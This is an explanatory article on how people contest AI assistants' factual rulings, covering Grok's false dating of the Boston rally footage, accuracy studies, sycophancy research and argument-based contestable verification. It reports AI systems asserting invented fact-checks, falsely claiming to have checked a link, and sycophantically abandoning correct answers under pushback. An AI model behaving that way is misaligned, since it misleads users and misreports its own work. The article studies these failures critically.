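# How people can dispute an AI's answers about facts: appeals, corrections and crowd review

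## What it means to appeal an AI's answer about a fact

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions in ordinary language. Many people use them to check facts. They paste in a headline, a photograph or a politician's claim, ask whether it is true, and get a reply within seconds. On the social network X (formerly Twitter), anyone can tag Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, under somebody else's post, and the answer appears publicly in the thread. The news outlet Indicator reported in January 2026 that "Is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

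Some AI answers are wrong, and people also dispute many that are right. They argue with the assistant, complain to the company, write public notes or go to court. Whether the answer changes depends on who hears the objection and what they must do about it. A few terms help distinguish these factors.

A *factual ruling* is an AI system's statement that a claim is true, false or unproven, given as an answer to rely on. *Contestation* is any attempt to get the system or its maker to change the ruling, withdraw it or mark it as disputed. An *appeal* is contestation through a set procedure that ends in a new decision. An angry reply to Grok is contestation, but it would be an appeal only if someone had to consider the objection and decide on it.

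A *correction* changes what the system tells later users. An appeal can succeed without one, as when an assistant concedes to the person disputing its answer but gives the next person the old answer. A company may also correct an answer that nobody formally challenged. Clicking the thumbs-down button under an answer is feedback, not an appeal or a correction. The company may study it or ignore it, and the user doesn't get a decision.

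### Who brings the challenge

The person who asked is the obvious challenger and often a badly equipped one, having asked because they did not know. Few may come back at all. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that 76.8% of the users in them had called on it just once. (A random sample will catch some regular users only once too, so the true share is probably lower.)

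The person or organisation that the claim is about usually knows more and has more to lose. In September 2025 Grok wrongly told X users that a Metropolitan Police video of a London rally came from an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. The police confirmed that the video was new, and landmarks in it supported this, according to Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025). The landmarks matter because the police were defending their own post, and a reviewer could hardly rely on their word alone.

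Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was a third party with evidence. Third parties may have the best evidence and no personal stake, but a procedure open only to the person who asked or the party harmed by the answer would exclude them. The AI's owner and governments may also want a different answer, and unlike everyone else, they may be able to force one without persuading anyone.

### An error, an open question or a quarrel over words

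On 18 October 2025 the American news channel MSNBC showed aerial pictures of a crowd on Boston Common, a large public park, at a "No Kings" rally against President Donald Trump. Posts on X then accused the channel of passing off footage from 2017 as new to fake a massive turnout. That accusation combines three questions that need different treatment.

Evidence can establish the date a camera took a picture. An AI that gives the wrong date has made a plain error, and the right outcome is to correct it.

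According to the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, organisers put the Boston crowd at 125,000 and the national total at up to 7 million, while the data journalist G. Elliott Morris estimated a national total of 5.2 to 8.2 million. These are all estimates, because nobody counted the people individually. If an assistant states one figure as fact, replacing it with another would still overstate what is known. The answer should carry a note that the number is disputed, listing the rival estimates and who made them.

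Two people can accept every figure above and still disagree about whether the turnout was "massive", because they define the word differently. A reviewer who ruled on this would be choosing a definition for everyone. It helps instead to explain which definition the answer uses and how the answer would change under a different one.

Mixing up these outcomes does harm. If enough complaints could get the date of the footage marked as "disputed", anyone could make a falsehood look like an open question by complaining about it. Reviewers who "corrected" answers about what counts as massive would be presenting opinions as facts.

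Real disputes are harder to sort this way than the Boston example suggests. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) looked at posts that Grok had judged true but that carried a crowd note, a short public comment by contributors to X's Community Notes programme. Of 171 such notes, 57.3% said the post's central claim was false. Another 37.4% did not dispute the claim but objected to its framing, missing context, a side detail or its being out of date. An AI model sorted the notes and no human checked the results, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that many apparent disagreements about truth are about something else.

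People can dispute even the label "unsettled." Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered about. When Wack and Warren gave 200 of those mixed cases to a model from the AI search company Perplexity, it rated the central claim accurate in 100 and inaccurate in 67. The model was instructed to overlook loose wording and missing context, so it was not answering quite the same question as Grok, which probably explains some of the difference.

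Rating scales raise the same problem. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models did poorly at predicting which of six labels PolitiFact had given to each of more than 6,000 claims. But a model can have every fact right and still predict the wrong label, because the line between "Half True" and "Mostly False" is partly a matter of convention.

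### How often the answers are wrong, and by whose standard

The fullest measurement is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers every English-language fact-checking request that X users made to Grok and to Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. These 1,671,841 requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's agreed 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

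At 64.0% agreement, two of these fact-checkers reviewing the same disputes would give different ratings in 36 cases out of 100. An appeal body therefore has no perfect standard for judging the AI. Its *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that it reverses, will reflect both the AI's mistakes and disagreements among reviewers.

Many of these differences may be mild, because a raw agreement rate counts "false" against "uncertain" as a disagreement, just like "false" against "true". Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings on 52.6% of the posts that both rated and directly contradicted each other on only 13.6%. On the remaining third, their ratings were less far apart. When competent reviewers split in this way, their disagreement is itself a reason to mark an answer as disputed.

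A September 2026 revision of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. In it, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap has shrunk from more than nine points to 1.4, and about half of that drop is because the fact-checkers agreed with each other less than in the earlier version.

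In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. People who trust a correct fact-check will presumably trust a wrong one as well. Participants who knew that a fact-check came from Grok responded along party lines, but those who knew it came from Perplexity did not, so knowing which AI made a fact-check affects whether people accept it.

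All of this concerns models from 2025, and people have kept asking for checks since. Wack and Warren drew a 10% sample of the posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok for a check in one of four stock phrases. The sample contained 47,899 posts, which implies roughly 480,000 over the two months. Newer accuracy results are better but uneven. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best chatbots got over 90% right when they could pick from a list of answers, but their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer freely, as they do when people normally ask them questions.

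Other tests have had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods in a trial by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings firm NewsGuard. But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Both results can be true, because an answer may reject a piece of propaganda and still get a date wrong.

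It also matters which version of an assistant gave the answer. In the first draft of their study, Renault and colleagues found that the versions of Grok that software developers use through its application programming interface (API) did better than the bot on X. The API versions' agreement with fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. The charity Full Fact logged 39 major errors in five months by putting viral claims to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. Google made the opposite point about Gemini in 2026, saying that the charity had used old models through a developer channel and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. If people disputing an answer don't note which product gave it and on what day, the company can reply about a different one.

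### The Boston footage from answer to record

A complete dispute would have six stages: an answer, an objection, evidence, a review, a change in the answer and a record of what happened. The dispute over the Boston footage went through some of these stages. It is more clear-cut than most disputes. It is also untypical, because only 5% of the answered queries in Wack and Warren's sample were about whether an image or video was authentic.

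Grok repeatedly told X users who asked about the MSNBC clip that it dated from 2017. Copeland, Ma and Malhotra, of the BBC's fact-checking team BBC Verify, tentatively traced the mistake to a crowd note written by another AI. That AI, "Zesty Walnut Grackle", was one of the automated contributors that X had admitted to Community Notes that September, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Its note gave three links, none of which showed that the footage was old. X displays a note publicly once contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful, but this one was still a proposal, labelled "Not shown on X. Needs ratings" in the screenshot that Thompson (2025) reproduced in *Fact Check* for the fact-checking site Lead Stories.

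Grok had apparently picked up a draft during retrieval, the step in which an assistant looks up documents before it answers, and treated it as a finding. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* (That's Nonsense, 2025) pointed out that the "multiple fact-checks" Grok mentioned did not exist. The two systems appeared to have reached the same date independently, but one had probably copied the other. People shared screenshots of both as proof of fraud, and Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of "dishonestly" circulating a video from 2017.

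The objection came from several sides at once. MSNBC's publicist told Thompson that the footage was from 18 October 2025, which was true but was also what an accused broadcaster would say. The independent evidence was better:

- Copeland and colleagues ran reverse image searches on several frames and found no copy online from before the rally. Such a search can miss old footage that nobody had posted, so they also matched signs, a tent and the stage with local coverage.
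- PolitiFact found similar aerial views that four Boston-area stations and one in New Hampshire had broadcast the same day.
- Thompson compared landmarks. The 2017 crowd had stood in a different part of the park, and another channel had shown the 2025 crowd live twenty minutes before MSNBC did.

X could have accessed some of this early on. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) shows that by late on 19 October, the Community Notes system already contained a contributor's note linking to same-day Boston video.

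No published account mentions anyone at X or xAI weighing the evidence and deciding the matter. The journalists did carry out an *independent review*, meaning a second decision by someone other than the system or team that made the first. They had no authority over Grok's answer, but they did have an audience. After a member of BBC Verify posted on X, Grok began to give the right date and cite BBC Verify for it. According to That's Nonsense, this change came two days after the wrong answers. Later users got the right date, so this was a correction, but it did not result from an appeal. Most likely, Grok's search had found a better source.

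The record of the error is also incomplete, and it survives mainly because reporters wrote it down. Copeland and colleagues asked xAI why Grok had made the claim, but their coverage that day included no reply. The note-writing bot eventually posted an admission with a screenshot of its own note, CJR reported. Cruz's post disappeared from his account. There is no sign that anyone told the users who had received the wrong date.

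Publishing a fact-check and hoping that the assistant finds it is an unreliable way to get a correction. Full Fact repeated its questions in 2026, after publishing its articles. Some answers had improved, often citing those articles, but others were still wrong. Grok dropped a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but denied in the same reply that he was the mayor. It is also hard to tell whether an article caused an improvement, because answers change anyway. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that some chatbots changed their answers to identical questions during ten weeks of daily questioning.

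Correcting the Boston answer did not stop Grok from making the same kind of mistake. In 2026 it misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station as footage from Tel Aviv. When a user asked whether a photograph of the Glasgow scene was real, Grok repeatedly and wrongly answered that it was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*. Grok later apologised for misidentifying the video.

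## Arguing with the assistant in the conversation

The easiest way to contest an answer is to reply "that's wrong". The assistant then generates a second answer from a longer input, called its *context*, which contains the question, the first answer and the objection. If it has a search tool, it may look for documents again or answer from the text it already has.

Winning an argument with an assistant does not change the underlying model, so it usually does not produce a correction. There are partial exceptions: some assistants carry notes about a user from one chat to the next, companies can train later models on old chats, and on X anyone reading the thread can see Grok change its answer. But nobody can count on these to change the answer that later users get.

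The user does not get an independent review, because the system that gave the answer also judges the objection. The outcome depends on whether the model can tell a good objection from a bad one. Models tend to agree with the user whatever the evidence, a known bias called *sycophancy*. One likely cause is that developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people favour agreement, as Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering and agreeable, according to *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025).

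### Giving up right answers and keeping wrong ones

When a user disputes an answer, a model can give in too easily, which is known as sycophancy, or reject a valid correction. The *abandonment rate* is the share of right answers that a model gives up when the user pushes back without evidence. The *missed-correction rate* is the share of wrong answers that it keeps even though the user has supplied good evidence.

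A model can easily avoid abandoning correct answers by never changing its answer, or avoid missing corrections by always giving in, but either policy makes the other error as frequent as possible. Reducing both errors requires some ability to judge the objection itself, not just a general tendency to agree or disagree with the user.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four small open models abandoned right answers and how often they failed to correct wrong ones. After each right answer, a simulated user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" After each wrong answer, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right one. The average rate of abandoning right answers ranged from 17.1% for Qwen3-8B to 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, and the rate of missed corrections ranged from about 36% to 46%.

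They then trained the models on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of abandoning right answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers the model corrected after reading a reference note, by 53.7 points. Many of the same components inside the models drove both the abandonments and the corrections, which may be why suppressing one suppressed the other.

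Many tests count changed answers without separating the two rates. *FIGS* (2026) applied one such scoring method to 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence partway through. The method recorded a flip in 25 of them, but the benchmark's own judge found nothing wrong with 14 of those. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark that challenged models on mathematics and medicine, reported a sycophancy rate near 58%, but *PARROT* (2025) points out that most of the changes were from wrong to right.

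The share of changed answers that are for the worse also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. *Jagged Judges* (2026) put pressure on AI models acting as judges. At most levels of pressure, 56–63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the right answer, and at the highest level 70% did. But a judge that starts out right 80% of the time has four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, so most of its changes could be for the worse even if it were more likely to change a wrong verdict than a right one.

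### How much a denial should count

Probability theory gives a standard for how a model ought to react. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that a video of a rally is new, and a user replies "that's wrong" and nothing more. People do deny true things, but they deny false things more often. Say that half of users would object to a wrong answer and a tenth would object to a right one, so that the denial is five times likelier if the answer is wrong. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

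odds after = odds before × (chance of the objection if the answer is right ÷ chance of it if the answer is wrong)

If the assistant is 95% sure of its answer, the odds that the answer is right are 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by five gives 3.8 to 1, or about 79%. The assistant should be less confident but still give the same answer.

Now suppose the user links to an upload dated 2017 that seems to show the same scene, and that such a source is fifty times more likely to turn up if the assistant's answer is wrong. Dividing the earlier odds of 19 to 1 by 50 gives odds of 0.38 to 1, or a probability of about 28%, that the answer is right. The assistant should now say that the video is probably old.

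The result also depends on how sure the assistant was to begin with. If it was 60% sure, the odds were 1.5 to 1, and the same bare denial lowers them to 0.3 to 1, or about 23%. Dropping a guess after an unsupported denial can therefore be reasonable rather than sycophantic.

Repeating an objection should count for very little. Someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not they are right, so the second denial adds almost no evidence. If the assistant treated each new "that's wrong" as fresh evidence, its confidence would fall from 95% to 79%, then 43%, then 13%, and the user would win the argument by typing the same thing three times.

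The figures of five and fifty are only illustrations. When an organised campaign is disputing a true answer, a denial may carry no information. Users can also invent sources, so the assistant should count a citation as fifty only after opening the source and confirming that it is real and bears on the claim.

### What happens when people push back

Assistants don't run this calculation, and in early tests their responses were far from its results. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, researchers gave ten models seven classification tasks and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026).

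In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the parts of a user's objection separately to see which ones change a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Each conversation then continued in several versions that differed only in the user's next message.

| User's next message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
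| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 71 | 12 |
| Says it is wrong and gives a wrong alternative | 30 | 0 |
| Gives a wrong alternative without criticism | 77 | 1 |
| Gives the right answer without criticism | 10 | 57 |
| Says it is wrong and gives the right answer | 15 | 65 |

(Most of the 15 losses in the last row are scoring errors, where the first answer was already right in different words.)

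When the user simply denied an answer, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and fixed only 15% of its wrong ones. These denials overturned far more well-grounded answers than five-to-one evidence against them should. When the user simply stated an alternative, the model mostly followed it, giving up 65% of its right answers for wrong suggestions and 70% of its wrong answers for right suggestions.

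*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports much the same behavior in two even smaller models, which gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and fixed 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. The trade-off between the two error rates is common but not universal. Tran also found that Phi-4 did much better, losing only eight right answers when the user argued for a wrong one and still fixing 50 wrong answers when the user supplied the right one.

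Current large models are much harder to argue out of simple facts. Yang and colleagues tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A simulated user asked a question, then argued for a wrong answer over three further messages. On common and clinical facts, the models ended up endorsing the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations.

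The models did worse on logic puzzles. They gave in 6.4% of the time when a single clue was enough to refute the user's answer, and 48.0% of the time when it took 12 or 16 clues. They mostly gave in on puzzles they couldn't solve anyway. On the harder puzzles, they conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not. When Yang and colleagues turned reasoning up to the maximum in two of the models, both solved nearly all the puzzles and neither adopted a wrong answer in any of the reasoning tasks.

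A model with little confidence in its own answer has some reason, by the Bayesian standard, to change its answer when the user disagrees. But it has no reason to endorse the user's answer as fact, and "I can't tell" would have been a better reply.

A dispute over yesterday's news probably resembles the hard puzzles more than the easy facts, because the model can't check the claim from memory. Yang and colleagues tested the models without the instructions that companies add to their products, so an assistant that searches the web may do better. The user was wrong about every question with a known answer, so the experiment measured whether the models abandoned correct answers, not whether they accepted valid corrections.

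One study included 25 questions about quantities that nobody has measured or that don't exist. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5 never asserted the user's figure, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations.

Models also give in easily on obscure facts. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that other AI models unanimously disagreed with them. On short questions about little-known facts, the models abandoned 71.0% of their right answers for the group's wrong one. The rate was 77.5% for numbers and 74.4% for dates, compared with 59.8% for people's names. These rates don't carry over directly to disputes with a single user, because a unanimous group is stronger evidence than one person. But dates and numbers are what people argue about when they dispute a video or a crowd size.

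Two models can also change the same number of answers for different reasons. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged several models on arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges. The replies with working usually ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often switched answers without showing its working. When the user asserted the opposite answer, it was more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one.

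A detailed first answer can make a mistake harder to correct. When Huang and Zhang planted a full but faulty calculation in Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply, challenges were 29 to 41 points less effective at getting the model to abandon the wrong answer than when the reply gave only the wrong value and verdict. The model still corrected the calculation in 57% of its replies to one challenge and 38% of its replies to the other.

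### Which objections work

Researchers often use a series of escalating objections. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), the user first simply denies the answer and names another, then claims to be an expert, then gives a justification, and finally cites a journal article by title. The user argues for a true answer in some cases and for a convincing falsehood written by an AI in others.

Claiming expertise, appealing to emotion or expressing great certainty seems to add little. In Yang and colleagues' test, plain repetition led the models to adopt the user's answer 15.0% of the time across all types of question. Adding an appeal to authority, popularity or another fallacy gave 12.9%, and emotional appeals gave 13.2%. Hussain and Nielbo found that claims from other AI models were less persuasive when they expressed great certainty. On the obscure facts, the rate of switching fell from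 71.0% to 58.3%.

Pushing back repeatedly also adds little. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, about 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end first appeared right after the first pushback.

Arguments can sway models even when they are bad. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, a one-line argument for the wrong answer raised the switching rate on obscure facts from 71.0% to 74.2%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems along with a wrong answer and a justification for it, and every model's accuracy fell. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that more detailed rebuttals can make models yield more, according to *Who Flips?* (2026). They also found that models often deferred to a counterargument in conversation even when they could pick the right response from the two side by side. This suggests that the conversation itself is part of the problem,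 and that comparing the two positions afresh might be fairer than continuing to argue.

False evidence can make a model abandon a correct verdict. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models real evidence about claims, as well as doctored versions with names swapped or the meaning reversed. In five of the seven, doctored evidence overturned correct verdicts at a higher rate than real evidence fixed wrong ones, though only barely in one case. When shown doctored evidence, DeepSeek-V3 kept 71.7% of the verdicts it had given consistently and correctly, while Llama 3 8B kept 30.0%.

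Models were less likely to correct wrong verdicts they were more confident in, as Bayes' rule suggests. When given real evidence, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 67.0% of the wrong verdicts it had given inconsistently but only 40.8% of those it had given every time. A user therefore needs much better evidence to change a verdict that is consistently wrong.

A user who quotes a real source is much more likely to correct a model if the quoted passage contains the answer. Tran took questions that four models had got wrong twice and showed the models one sentence from a relevant document. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence included the right answer and 20 of 330 when it did not. Starting a new chat, which people often recommend, fixed none of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 errors.

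How a user presents a correction also matters, though it shouldn't. Ma and colleagues gave models the same reference note either as a note or as the user's own opinion ("I think..."). Presenting it as an opinion lowered the correction rate by about 7 to 15 points. A user who knows the answer would do better to paste in the passage than to paraphrase it as a belief. A user who isn't sure can, as Yang and colleagues advise, ask the assistant to compare the candidate answers without saying which one they favour.

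### Teaching models to do both

The obvious remedy is to train models on both misleading and sound arguments. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a training set with "resist" examples, which reward refuting a misleading argument, and "relent" examples, which reward accepting a sound one. Ma and colleagues tried a similar mixture. It helped in many cases, but the two abilities did not both improve in seven of their 16 combinations of model and dataset.

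Changing only the instructions involves the same trade-off. Hussain and Nielbo compared several prompts designed to stop models from following a mistaken group. With the strongest published prompt, Reflection, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers on a general-knowledge exam but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that countermeasures for AI judges that receive a hint about the verdict also suppressed helpful changes more than harmful ones.

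In Hussain and Nielbo's test, working through the question step by step improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in exam subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On hard science questions and obscure facts, reasoning brought the usual trade-off. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also found that general instructions to reason or reflect did not reliably reduce harmful changes while preserving helpful ones.

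These results are compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that maximum reasoning eliminated concessions on puzzles. A puzzle contains everything needed to check the answer. The assistant can't work out when someone filmed a rally by reasoning alone, so it has to look for evidence in disputes of that kind.

### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. When OpenAI revised it in February 2025, it said it wanted models to act "like a firm sounding board", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists that version's rules, which include not lying, not being sycophantic, avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. Under the sycophancy rule, the facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrased the question, and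 the assistant should not change its position solely to agree with the user.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to limit the harm from mistakes by expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. In a dispute, that would mean showing the evidence behind the answer.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for good conduct. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even where that conflicts with an official body's position. It also asks Claude to be tactful without sacrificing honesty, and to tell people things they may not want to hear.

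Both documents point towards the Bayesian approach, in which the model keeps a well-supported answer when the user merely objects and changes it when the evidence changes. But they only set standards for the model's conduct, and don't give the user a second reviewer or a record of the decision.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override most of the Model Spec's guidelines, so a business that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model could presumably make it more agreeable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, so a current model may fall short of it.

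### How people word their corrections

Real users rarely sound like the scripts in these experiments. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis, searched a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations for cases where the user recognised an error and pursued it over several messages. Erdal found 24 and identified four ways of responding:

- Some users stated what they knew and how it conflicted with the answer.
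- Others tested the chatbot with a question whose answer they already had.
- Some proposed an explanation for the error, asking for instance whether the chatbot had made the answer up.
- Others simply complained.

The sample is too small and selective to tell how common each response is. But only the first response reliably gives the model the information that worked best in Tran's experiment. A user who asks a test question withholds that information, and a complaint is close to a bare denial. In one conversation, a user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop kept getting bad links and finally wrote, "wrong again. I have to find it myself."

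The chatbot apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked the link. Erdal points out that a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier reply. When a user asks for an explanation, it generates one that fits the conversation so far, including the user's theory of what went wrong. An apology is therefore poor evidence that the first answer was false, since the assistant may also confess to inventing a true answer if the user accuses it of doing so.

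## Objecting to a particular piece of evidence or reasoning

Someone who replies "that's wrong" disputes the whole answer, even if the only problem is one bad source. The AI may then change its answer out of sycophancy, whether or not the objection is sound. *Computational argumentation* is a branch of AI that represents disputes as networks of arguments. Researchers in this field have tried breaking a verdict on a factual claim into sources, arguments and weights, so that a user can challenge one part and a fixed calculation produces the new verdict.

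### From arguments to a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built such a system, which they call an argumentative language model or ArgLLM. It works in three steps:

1. A language model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. In a deeper version, it then writes one argument for and one against each of those.
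2. The model rates how valid and convincing each argument is, from 0 to 1. This rating is the argument's *base score*. The claim itself also gets a base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate that the claim is true.
3. A formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. Above 0.5 the verdict is "true", and otherwise it is "false".

The third step is pure arithmetic, so the same arguments and scores always give the same verdict.

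The formula, called DF-QuAD, starts with the arguments that have nothing attached to them. Their final strength is simply their base score. It then works towards the claim. For each argument on the way, it pools the strengths of all the attacking arguments, and separately those of all the supporting ones:

pooled strength = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the strengths of the arguments on that side, and a side with no arguments has a pooled strength of 0. If b is the base score, S the pooled support and A the pooled attack, then:

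- when S is at least as large as A, final strength = b + (1 − b) × (S − A)
- when A is larger, final strength = b − b × (A − S)

This example uses the dispute over the Boston video, with invented scores. The claim that MSNBC's footage dates from 2017 starts with a strength of 0.5. A note on X supports the claim by giving that date and three links, and this argument scores 0.8. MSNBC's statement that the footage is new counts against the claim and scores 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, which gives the incorrect verdict "true".

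A user opens the links and finds that none of them shows that the footage is old. They add this as an attack on the note, and it gets a score of 0.9. The note's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The claim's strength becomes 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.08) = 0.24, and the verdict changes to "false". The user changed the verdict by discrediting one source, without having to prove when the rally was filmed.

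*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website that works this way. The site displays the arguments as a tree. Users can change a base score with a slider, add their own arguments or upload a document for the model to draw on, and the site revises its verdict. It handles only yes-or-no questions and one user at a time.

### Who sets the scores

In the Boston example, a score of 0.25 for the user's argument would have been enough to flip the verdict, so whoever assigns the scores largely controls the verdict.

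Freedman and colleagues proved that under DF-QuAD, adding an argument against a claim, or raising the score of an existing one, never makes the claim stronger. This doesn't guarantee that the verdict gets closer to the truth, because a false argument moves the result as far as a true one with the same score. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies the same kind of scoring to descriptions of data, notes that the framework sets the range of base scores but an assessor must supply the values. The results are not calibrated probabilities, so a final strength of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of being true.

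Letting users set the scores is fine when they are exploring a question alone, but in a public dispute it would let anyone pick the verdict. If the model sets them, the same model that gave the disputed answer also reviews the challenge, although it now has to assess one specific statement. If a company sets them, it can win disputes by marking down sources it dislikes. It would be safer to let the challenger write the argument and have an independent reviewer score it.

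Users can also easily exploit the formula by submitting many weak arguments. Ten arguments that score 0.2 each have a pooled strength of 0.89, which is higher than a single good argument at 0.8. That would be reasonable if the ten were independent, but not if they reworded the same point, so the system needs to merge duplicates before it calculates the pooled strength.

### What the structure costs in accuracy

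Freedman and colleagues compared ArgLLMs with two ordinary methods: asking the model directly whether a claim is true, and asking it to reason step by step first. Each test had 500 claims, half of them true. These are the percentages of correct verdicts for the version with one argument on each side:

| Model and type of claim | Direct question | Step by step | ArgLLM starting from the model's estimate | ArgLLM starting from 0.5 |
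|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, common misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, questions needing several facts | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 85 | 85 | 83 | 74 |

When the displayed arguments alone decided the verdict, accuracy was 4 to 12 points lower than when the model was asked directly. Starting from the model's own estimate closed most of that gap. But that estimate is a number with no reasons attached, so much of the accuracy seems to come from the one part of the tree that users can overwrite but can't argue with.

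The gap persists with a recent model. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of debates and discussions. The model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly and 65.7% as an ArgLLM with a neutral start. Fact-checking is a different task, and for that the paper tested ArgRAG, a related system that builds its arguments from retrieved documents. ArgRAG got 62.3% of a set of real-world claims right, while the same model got 78.0% right by simply reading the same ten pieces of evidence.

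Han and colleagues did better with a method that looks for contradictions between pieces of evidence and lets the more credible piece override the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline said it had, but according to the article itself, the hole was a tear caused by vomiting. With ordinary retrieval, the model answered yes. The new method rated the passage from the article above the headline (0.62 against 0.40), and the model correctly answered no. A version of this method scored 80.5% on the real-world claims.

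That improvement gives up part of the original aim. The language model reads which evidence survived and then makes the final decision without having to follow a formula, so a user who gets a bad source struck out can't be sure the verdict will change accordingly.

### Changing one verdict or the rule behind many

The user's actions in the Boston example affected only one verdict. The next person to ask about the video would get a new set of arguments, which might include the same worthless note. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls this *local* contestability. A system is *globally* contestable if an objection to one case can change the shared reasoning and so improve decisions on other cases.

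ArgEval is a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It reads the clinical guidelines once and builds a general tree of arguments for each treatment. Each argument carries conditions, such as the patient's age. For a particular patient, the system removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold and calculates the result from the rest. Editing an argument in the general tree can therefore change the advice for every patient the argument applies to.

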